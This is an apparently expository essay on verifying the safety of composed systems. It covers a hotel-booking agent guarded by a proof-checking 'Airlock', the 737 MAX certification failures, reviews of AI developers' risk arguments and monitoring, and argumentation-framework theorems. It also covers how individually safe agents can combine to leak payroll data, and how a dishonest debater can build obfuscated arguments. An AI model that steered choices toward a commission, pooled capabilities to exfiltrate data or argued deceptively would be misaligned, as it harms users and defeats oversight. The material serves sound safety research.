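The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so its agent tries to book that one first. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating from a model that both sides chose in advance. The hotel gets a 5, which is too low, and asking again only returns the same recorded rating. The agent books a hotel rated 8 instead. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock only checks whether the recipient is on the list, so it blocks this too without detecting that the email is a trick.

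Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the task for every possible agent, including a malicious one. This guarantee is much stronger than testing could provide, but it depends on the proof checker and the Airlock's software working correctly and on accurate descriptions of what the tools do.

The hotel agent's mistake could recur if one of those descriptions is wrong. Suppose the description says that the booking tool reads the day first, but the tool reads the month first. The agent could then correctly prove that its call books 5 March, the Airlock would accept the proof, and the tool would reserve 3 May. To guard against this kind of problem, Ciliberto and colleagues expect both sides to review the evidence that the descriptions are accurate before signing, and they make someone answerable for each remaining assumption.

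Their approach has an advantage over an informal contract because people can't leave a tool out altogether. The agent can't prove anything about a tool that nobody has described. People can still describe the tool wrongly or leave out details, such as how the booking service in the travel example turns the agent's nights 1, 2 and 3 into calendar dates.

### The 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when nobody properly checks the links. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a software function called MCAS had activated. In certain conditions, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down.

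The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

The rules encouraged a piecemeal approach. The FAA treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to assess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes or with how systems and people interacted.

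Boeing first needed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The reviewers' chairman said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessments to match, and nobody identified how the new version might add to the pilots' workload. Some of the design's data and assumptions came from an earlier version of the aircraft, without enough analysis of whether they still applied.

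One assumption was about the pilots. If MCAS activated by mistake, they would have one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A crew that took eight seconds would have to deal with twice as much. The reviewers could find no studies that supported the FAA guidance behind the four seconds. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. Airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't.

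Boeing also took a probability from guidance with a different purpose. It had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was at most 10<sup>−7</sup>. Its assessment combined the probability of the failure with a 10<sup>−3</sup> probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. If the two are multiplied, the failure itself can have a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, a thousand times higher, and still meet the target. The reviewers thought the 10<sup>−3</sup> figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests, so in Kelly's terms, Boeing used the evidence without its context.

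The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information about it was fragmented and went to separate groups, so even a careful reader would have struggled to put it together. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the board responsible for training wasn't fully aware of it and couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, and that this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

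The layered account here was a collection of assessments and compliance documents, each covering part of the aircraft. An important part of the fault lay between MCAS and the crew, since the software's safety depended on the crews reacting in a way they did not. The account included the four-second assumption without a good reason to believe it, and it took two crashes to reveal the problem. Part of the fault also lay in the design of MCAS itself, which the reviewers thought a single failure could activate by mistake.

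Kelly's method involved both dividing the work into parts and checking that the parts fitted together. The reviewers' main complaint about the MAX concerned the checking, so it would be unfair to count the MAX as a failure of modular safety cases.

Boeing later produced an integrated safety assessment of the redesigned system, dated August 2020. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board wanted both a bottom-up analysis, which starts with the failure of a part and follows its effects, and a top-down analysis, which starts with a danger to the aircraft and identifies everything that could cause it. The board asked Boeing to use the top-down analysis to verify that the bottom-up analysis had covered combinations of failures in the speed trim system (which includes MCAS) and the wing spoilers.

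Testing in Boeing's engineering simulator still revealed an issue with possible failures in the flight control computer's processor and memory, and the board then evaluated new monitors to detect such failures. The board also asked about a warning that should have appeared on every aircraft when the sensors measuring the angle of the airflow disagreed. The warning had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so an engineer could have tested it on one of those aircraft and found nothing wrong.

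### Recording reasons for doubt

A safety case can give readers too much confidence, because every part of it exists to support the conclusion. Some engineers therefore add *defeaters*, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. A defeater for the hotel agent might be "The booking tool may read the date in a different order." The engineers must then answer it with evidence, change the system, or admit that the doubt remains. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added a notation for such challenges, so they can appear in the same diagram as the claims.

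McGeorge and Glomsrud's two questions are a systematic way to look for defeaters. The hotel agent's four contracts and four links would produce eight questions, which two engineers could probably work through in an afternoon. In the 2025 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud reject giving each claim a numerical confidence score, because nobody has an objective way to choose the numbers. They prefer arguments that survive every serious attempt to defeat them.

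An obvious doubt about the MAX assessment was that pilots may take longer than four seconds to respond, and evidence for it was already available. A NASA study published in 2013, four years before the FAA certified the aircraft, found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. FAA studies going back to 1997 found that private pilots sometimes took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Raising this doubt would have taken little imagination, but it would have required someone with the job of looking for it and the authority to make Boeing respond.

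Other defeaters are harder to think of, and researchers have started using language models to suggest them. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tried this on safety arguments for two systems. The models found doubts that people had already identified, as well as plausible new ones. This is promising, but two systems are a small sample. A model might easily suggest a mix-up over dates, because that mistake is common, but it would be less likely to guess a convention that only one company's software uses unless it was also given the code or documentation.

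### AI developers' own safety arguments

AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind about their own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Reviewing a model at each stage makes sense because its surroundings can change even if the model does not. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. An argument that relied on this restriction would not apply to a model that customers connect to their email, so the next review would need other support for the same conclusion.

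METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined such an argument in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

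METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This looks like detail hidden inside a layer rather than an interface failure. The examples apparently concerned how well the monitoring did its own job. The public version left out existing information about the monitoring, so readers had to treat it largely as a closed box, and METR changed its opinion after looking further inside. Finding the problem would not have required comparing what the monitoring passed to other safeguards with what they expected.

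However, METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic could later cause an interface failure. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the argument assumes that their capabilities are limited, which will stop being true as the models improve. Someone might reuse the conclusion that the risk is low in an argument about a newer model without including that assumption, much as Boeing reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft.

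## Formal results: when checking each part settles the whole

Anyone who judges a safety case module by module hopes that sound modules make a sound argument. Computer scientists have worked out when this is true for some simple models. These models leave out nearly everything about real systems, but they allow proofs that show exactly where sound parts fail to make a sound whole.

### Arguments and labels

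In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as an *argumentation framework*, a pair (Ar, att) where Ar is a set of arguments and att lists which argument attacks which. The framework leaves out the content of the arguments.

Baroni, Boella and colleagues (2014), in *On the Input/Output behavior of argumentation frameworks*, give each argument one of three labels:

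- *In* (accepted), if every argument that attacks it is out.
- *Out* (rejected), if at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- *Undecided*, if none of its attackers is in but at least one is undecided.

Suppose one person argues that a conference is on 5 March because the programme gives that date. A second person objects that the programme is last year's, and a third replies that the cover shows this year. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it is accepted. The second is therefore rejected, and the first is accepted.

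A labelling that meets these conditions throughout is *complete*. If arguments attack one another in a circle, there may be several complete labellings, and other rules choose among them:

- The *grounded* rule picks the labelling that accepts and rejects as little as possible. There is always exactly one.
- The *preferred* rule picks those that accept and reject as much as possible.
- The *stable* rule picks those that leave nothing undecided. There may be none, for example if the only argument attacks itself.

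The grounded rule seems the natural choice for safety because it accepts an argument only if the reasons for it lead back to arguments that nothing attacks.

### Checking a part as a closed box

Baroni and colleagues divide a framework into parts and ask whether each part can be labelled separately. The inputs of a part are the outside arguments that attack it. To check the part alone, they fix the labels of its inputs and replace everything else outside it with simple stand-ins. If an input should be out, they add an unattacked argument that attacks it. If it should be undecided, they make it attack itself. If it should be in, they leave it unattacked. Programmers similarly test a component using a stand-in that always returns the same answer.

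A combination of labels passes if every part's labels obey the rule, given the labels of the other parts. Let L be the set of labellings that the rule allows for the whole framework, and U the set of combinations that pass in every part. Two properties then matter:

- The rule is *top-down decomposable* if L ⊆ U for every framework and every way of dividing it. Every correct labelling of the whole passes all the local checks.
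- The rule is *bottom-up decomposable* if U ⊆ L. Everything that passes all the local checks is a correct labelling of the whole.

If a rule has only the first property, local checks can show that a labelling is wrong but can't show that it is right.

### Two arguments in two parts

The smallest example has two arguments. Let a be "05/03 means 5 March, not 3 May" and b be "05/03 means 3 May, not 5 March". They attack each other. The team behind the hotel agent's retriever is responsible for a, and the team behind the booking tool is responsible for b.

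The whole framework has three complete labellings: a in and b out, b in and a out, or both undecided. The grounded rule selects the last, because each argument is attacked only by the other.

Suppose the two teams propose "a in, b out" and check it separately under the grounded rule. The retriever's team takes b's label as given, and with b out, a has to be in. The tool's team takes a's label as given, and with a in, b has to be out. Each team has only one permitted label, so that label is also the most cautious one. Both checks pass, although the grounded rule leaves both arguments undecided when it is applied to them together.

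| Rule | Labellings of the whole | Combinations that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three | All three |
| Grounded | Both undecided | All three |
| Preferred | a in, b out; b in, a out | All three |
| Stable | a in, b out; b in, a out | The same two |

The layered account consists of two verdicts, each correct given the other. The retriever's team accepts a because the tool's team has rejected b, and the tool's team rejected b because the retriever's team accepts a. An auditor who checked each team separately would find nothing wrong with its reasoning. But accepting b and rejecting a would have passed the same checks, so they provide no evidence about the date. Someone has to look at both parts together to notice that neither team consulted the programme.

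Two components that each rely on the other's verdict can both be wrong. A planner might skip checking a request because the tool is supposed to reject bad ones, while the tool accepts whatever the planner has approved. Contracts don't prevent this if each component guarantees its result only if the other's is correct, because both contracts hold even when both results are wrong.

Local and global answers agree under the complete rule because it requires only that the labels fit together, which can be checked by comparing neighbouring labels. The grounded rule also requires that no more arguments be accepted or rejected than necessary, and that depends on the whole framework.

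Independent evidence would solve the problem. Suppose the retriever's team adds an argument c, "the programme's other dates include 20/03, so the day comes first", which attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so c is in, which makes b out and a in. No other combination passes the local checks, even though a and b still attack each other across the boundary.

### Keeping every cycle inside one part

Another solution is to put a and b in the same part. Two arguments belong to the same *strongly connected component* if a chain of attacks leads from the first to the second and another leads back. Baroni and colleagues prove that the grounded and preferred rules become decomposable in both directions if each strongly connected component stays within a single part.

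| Rule | Whole to parts | Parts to whole | Both directions, if every cycle stays inside one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preferred | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ideal | No | No | No |
| Semi-stable | No | No | No |

The parts may still attack each other in both directions, as long as no chain of attacks runs from an argument in one part, through another part, and back to the same argument. An engineer could therefore keep most of the divisions in a large argument and merge only the parts that such a chain connects.

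The last two rules fail even then. The semi-stable rule leaves as few arguments undecided as possible, and a choice that looks harmless in one part can leave an argument undecided in another.

The ideal rule accepts or rejects an argument only if every preferred labelling does the same. Its failure is especially relevant to layered explanations because it happens when information flows in only one direction. In Baroni and colleagues' example, the first part contains A, B and C, which all attack one another, and the second contains D and E, which attack each other. C also attacks D.

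The whole framework has five preferred labellings, and no argument is labelled "in" in all five, so the ideal rule leaves every argument undecided. But the second part receives only the label "undecided" for C. D can't be "in" when C is undecided, so the second part rejects D and accepts E. This is wrong because C is "out" in four of the five preferred labellings, and D is "in" in two of those four. The label passed to the second part is correct but doesn't give it enough information. The mistake is easy to make, since other researchers had published a result that this example contradicts.

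All these theorems concern conflicts that somebody has written down. If nobody records that a and b conflict, every rule accepts both, whether people check the framework in parts or as a whole. Contracts have the same weakness when someone leaves out an assumption.

### Replacing a part with a summary

Baroni and colleagues also ask when a simpler part can replace an existing one without affecting the labels outside it. They regard summarising, which removes detail, and explaining, which adds it, as replacements of this kind.

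Some summaries are safe. A chain of four arguments, each attacking the next, has the same effect on its surroundings as a chain of two, provided that only the first argument has attackers outside the chain and only the last attacks anything outside it. Under the same condition, any even-length chain behaves like a chain of two, and any odd-length chain behaves like a single argument.

Other summaries are accurate under one rule and misleading under another. Suppose a and b both attack the argument "the guest needs no room before June". Under the preferred rule, one of the two readings always wins, and either one defeats that argument, so we could replace both with a single undisputed objection, "the guest needs a room in spring". Under the grounded rule, a and b are undecided, so the argument they attack is undecided too, yet with the summary in their place it would be defeated. Most people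 would find the summary reasonable here, but a summary of two conflicting sensor readings could hide the conflict that an engineer needs to see.

### Splitting richer frameworks

Researchers also divide frameworks to save computing time. In 2011 Baumann proved that if attacks run only from the first part to the second, one can solve the first part, adjust the second to reflect the result, and then solve the second. This works for the complete, grounded, preferred and stable rules. The adjustment deletes arguments in the second part that the first part has defeated. If an undecided argument in the first part attacks an argument in the second, the adjustment makes the second argument attack itself, so it cannot be accepted.

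Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran (2026), in *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, extend this to collective attacks, in which several arguments succeed only together. Suppose a (in the first part) and w (in the second) jointly attack x, which is also in the second part. What the second part needs to know depends on a's label:

- If a is in, w can now defeat x alone.
- If a is out, the attack disappears.
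- If a is undecided, w and x together attack x, so that anyone who accepts w can't accept x as well.

Buraglio and colleagues prove that the method finds all the right labellings for the same four rules. They also adapt it to frameworks whose attacks follow from assumptions and rules of inference. For the stable rule, they allow some attacks from the second part back to the first. The method guesses the labels of the arguments these attacks target and keeps only the guesses that the second part confirms.

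Arguments that support one another are harder to split. In *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (Berthold, Blümel and colleagues, 2026), accepting all the supporters of an argument means having to accept that argument too. Suppose y and z together support x, all three are in the second part, and the first part defeats x. The older method would delete x along with the support link from y and z to x. It could then accept y and z together, even though they imply x, which the first part has already defeated.

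Berthold and colleagues revise the method to prevent such mistakes and prove that the revised version works for most of the common rules. It works only partly for the grounded rule, and when supports cross the boundary it finds only some of the preferred and grounded outcomes. An engineer could trust an outcome it found but couldn't conclude that there were no others.

Collective attacks show that a division can still be possible when a result depends on members of two parts at once, but the second part must receive the first part's results. Several proofs about combined AI agents describe what happens when each agent is checked without information about the others.

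### Safe agents that are unsafe together

Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but can't open the files. Neither can leak the payroll alone, but together they can if the first passes a file to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in general form. A system has a set of capabilities and some rules of the form S → T, meaning that anyone with all the capabilities in S can obtain those in T. The *closure* cl(A) is the set of all capabilities reachable from a starting set A by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

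Let u<sub>1</sub> be reading the payroll, u<sub>2</sub> be sending email outside the company, and f be the forbidden leak. The only rule is {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → f. Then

cl({u<sub>1</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>}

cl({u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>2</sub>}

cl({u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}

Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because each capability the pair can reach is then one that at least one of the agents can reach alone.

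Rules that need several capabilities are common. A travel agent's price comparison may need the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found at least one such dependency in 42.6%. An automatic rule identified many of them, though two people who labelled a sample of one benchmark agreed fairly well (kappa 0.81). The condition for the proof is therefore often met, but the figure doesn't measure how often the result of a combination is dangerous.

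Spera also gives an exact test for a group of agents. The group is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities include some minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Here {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} is such a set.

The paper classes the problem of recognising a minimal unsafe set as coNP-complete, which would mean there is probably no fast method. This seems to be a mistake, because one can compute the closure of the set and then recompute it with each member left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven runs of an algorithm the paper proves to be fast.

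Listing every minimal unsafe set can be slow because there may be so many. If a forbidden result needs 20 conditions, and each condition has its own two capabilities, either of which satisfies it, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. Engineers can check a particular group without the list by pooling the group's capabilities and computing one closure.

The joint check takes little computation because the model makes the crude assumption that agents in a group can share everything. The check would therefore flag the payroll reader and the emailer even if no message could pass between them, so it may give false alarms in a system whose designers have kept agents apart.

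Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. For each number k, they define two agents. The sender α<sub>k</sub> sends k to the other agent and stops. The receiver β<sub>k</sub> runs a dangerous program if it receives k, and otherwise stops. Both are safe alone, because the sender never runs a program and the receiver never gets a message. In a pair, the number works like a password:

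| | Receiver β<sub>1</sub> | Receiver β<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Sender α<sub>1</sub> | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sender α<sub>2</sub> | Safe | Unsafe |

They use this to show that no list of approved agents can be exactly right. Suppose a pair is safe if and only if both its members are on the list. Since α<sub>1</sub> with β<sub>2</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> with β<sub>1</sub> are both safe pairs, all four agents must be on the list. The list then approves α<sub>1</sub> with β<sub>1</sub>, which is unsafe.

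Checking the whole system at once works in this model if the agents' memory, message sizes and tool running times are limited and a program can recognise the dangerous requests. Franco and Gershenson treat the group as one larger agent and simulate it until it stops, makes a dangerous request or returns to an earlier state. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 100 states, two agents have up to 10,000 joint states and ten have up to 10<sup>20</sup>.

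### What the small counterexamples rule out

Spera's counterexample has three capabilities and one rule, and Spera calls it "intentionally minimal". Anticipating the objection that such a small example tells us little about real systems, Spera argues that its simplicity is a strength, because it shows that the failure needs neither a complicated system nor a hostile designer. Spera also acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access they shouldn't have.

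One counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that safe agents make a safe system, and a company might well rely on that rule. But the proofs rule out only guarantees that rely solely on each agent being safe when alone. A guarantee that also uses information about how the agents connect, such as contracts whose links somebody has checked, is still possible.

Spera's further claim that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong, because a company can make the test for each component stricter. If it bans all its agents from sending email outside the company, no group of them can leak the payroll in this way, however many join. But such a policy has a drawback, as the password example shows. Any list that never approves an unsafe pair must also exclude some agents that would have been harmless with the right partner. Banning outside email may be reasonable for an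 agent that handles payroll, but not for one that answers customers.

### A single flaw in a long argument

In the examples so far, every part could pass its own check while the whole failed. In a long argument, by contrast, the conclusion is correct if every step is correct. Checking all the steps would therefore verify the conclusion, but there may be too many to check.

Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them hold is

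0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

A reader who checks one step of an argument at random may find it correct 99 times in 100, yet the conclusion may well be wrong. At that reliability, an argument that needs every step is more likely to fail than to hold once it has 69 steps.

This matters for AI debate, a proposal for supervising models on questions that people can't easily answer. Two models argue for opposite answers. They break the dispute into smaller claims and keep dividing one of those until it is simple enough for a human judge to settle. The judge sees only a small part of the argument and relies on the honest debater to steer the debate towards the flaw in the other's argument.

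In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which of the many steps is at fault. The honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

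The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater can prove that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing each range in the same way.

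Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about factors is much easier to check than a search for them. But they also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

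Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then defends both claims in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. In one honest physics argument, Barnes and Christiano had written out about 30 steps and were less than halfway through. The largest disagreement over any simple claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. This is good evidence that the problem arises in practice, but it is limited because nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

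The fault in an obfuscated argument usually lies inside one step, so it isn't an interface failure. But the honest debater is in much the same position as Claude Code's users, who could tell that something was wrong but not where.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw. Random checks are likely to find one if the argument is short enough, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

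### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator model assigns a probability to each combination of true and false claims. The prover then picks one claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement decides the last round.

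In the last round the prover's reward is

s × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 for a bet that p is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose ten claims include exactly one false one and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise:

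0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting the other way also gives 0 on average. The prover can profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. The estimator can also state that exactly one claim is false, so its probabilities are consistent with its view that the conclusion is wrong. Earlier rounds use similar bets to check that the estimator's probabilities at one level agree with those at the next.

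This removes the advantage of obfuscation, but makes it harder to defend some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins under two conditions:

- *Provability*: a model of the prover's kind can correctly answer the original question and every smaller claim in the argument. It may fail on a small share of questions.
- *Stability*: small doubts about the smaller claims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small.

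For example, suppose two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority. The chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most four times the chance that a given study is wrong, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any of its ten steps fails has ρ = 10, the worst possible value for ten steps. Training needs roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the protocol has no real advantage over choosing claims at random.

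Stability is required only for the honest prover to win. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from gaining an advantage, so the protocol tends to reject an unstable but correct argument rather than accept a wrong one. Rejecting a correct argument is the safer error, but it could be a serious limitation in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use the protocol for other claims.

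The guarantee has other limits. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It assumes that the final human judgements are right. The estimator may also need much more computing power if each claim has many subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size grows with q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims, so going from five to ten subclaims multiplies the bound by about 65,000.

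The proof shows that a good estimator of this size exists, but not how to train one, because the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The theory alone does not yet show how well the protocol would work with real language models.

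The stability condition is a problem for many safety arguments about composed AI systems, because they rely on every component and every interface working. One false claim about any of these defeats the argument, so even an honest prover could struggle to defend it. Independent safeguards would make the argument more stable. For example, if the hotel emailed the guest a confirmation with the month written out, one wrong assumption about dates would not by itself leave the guest without a room.
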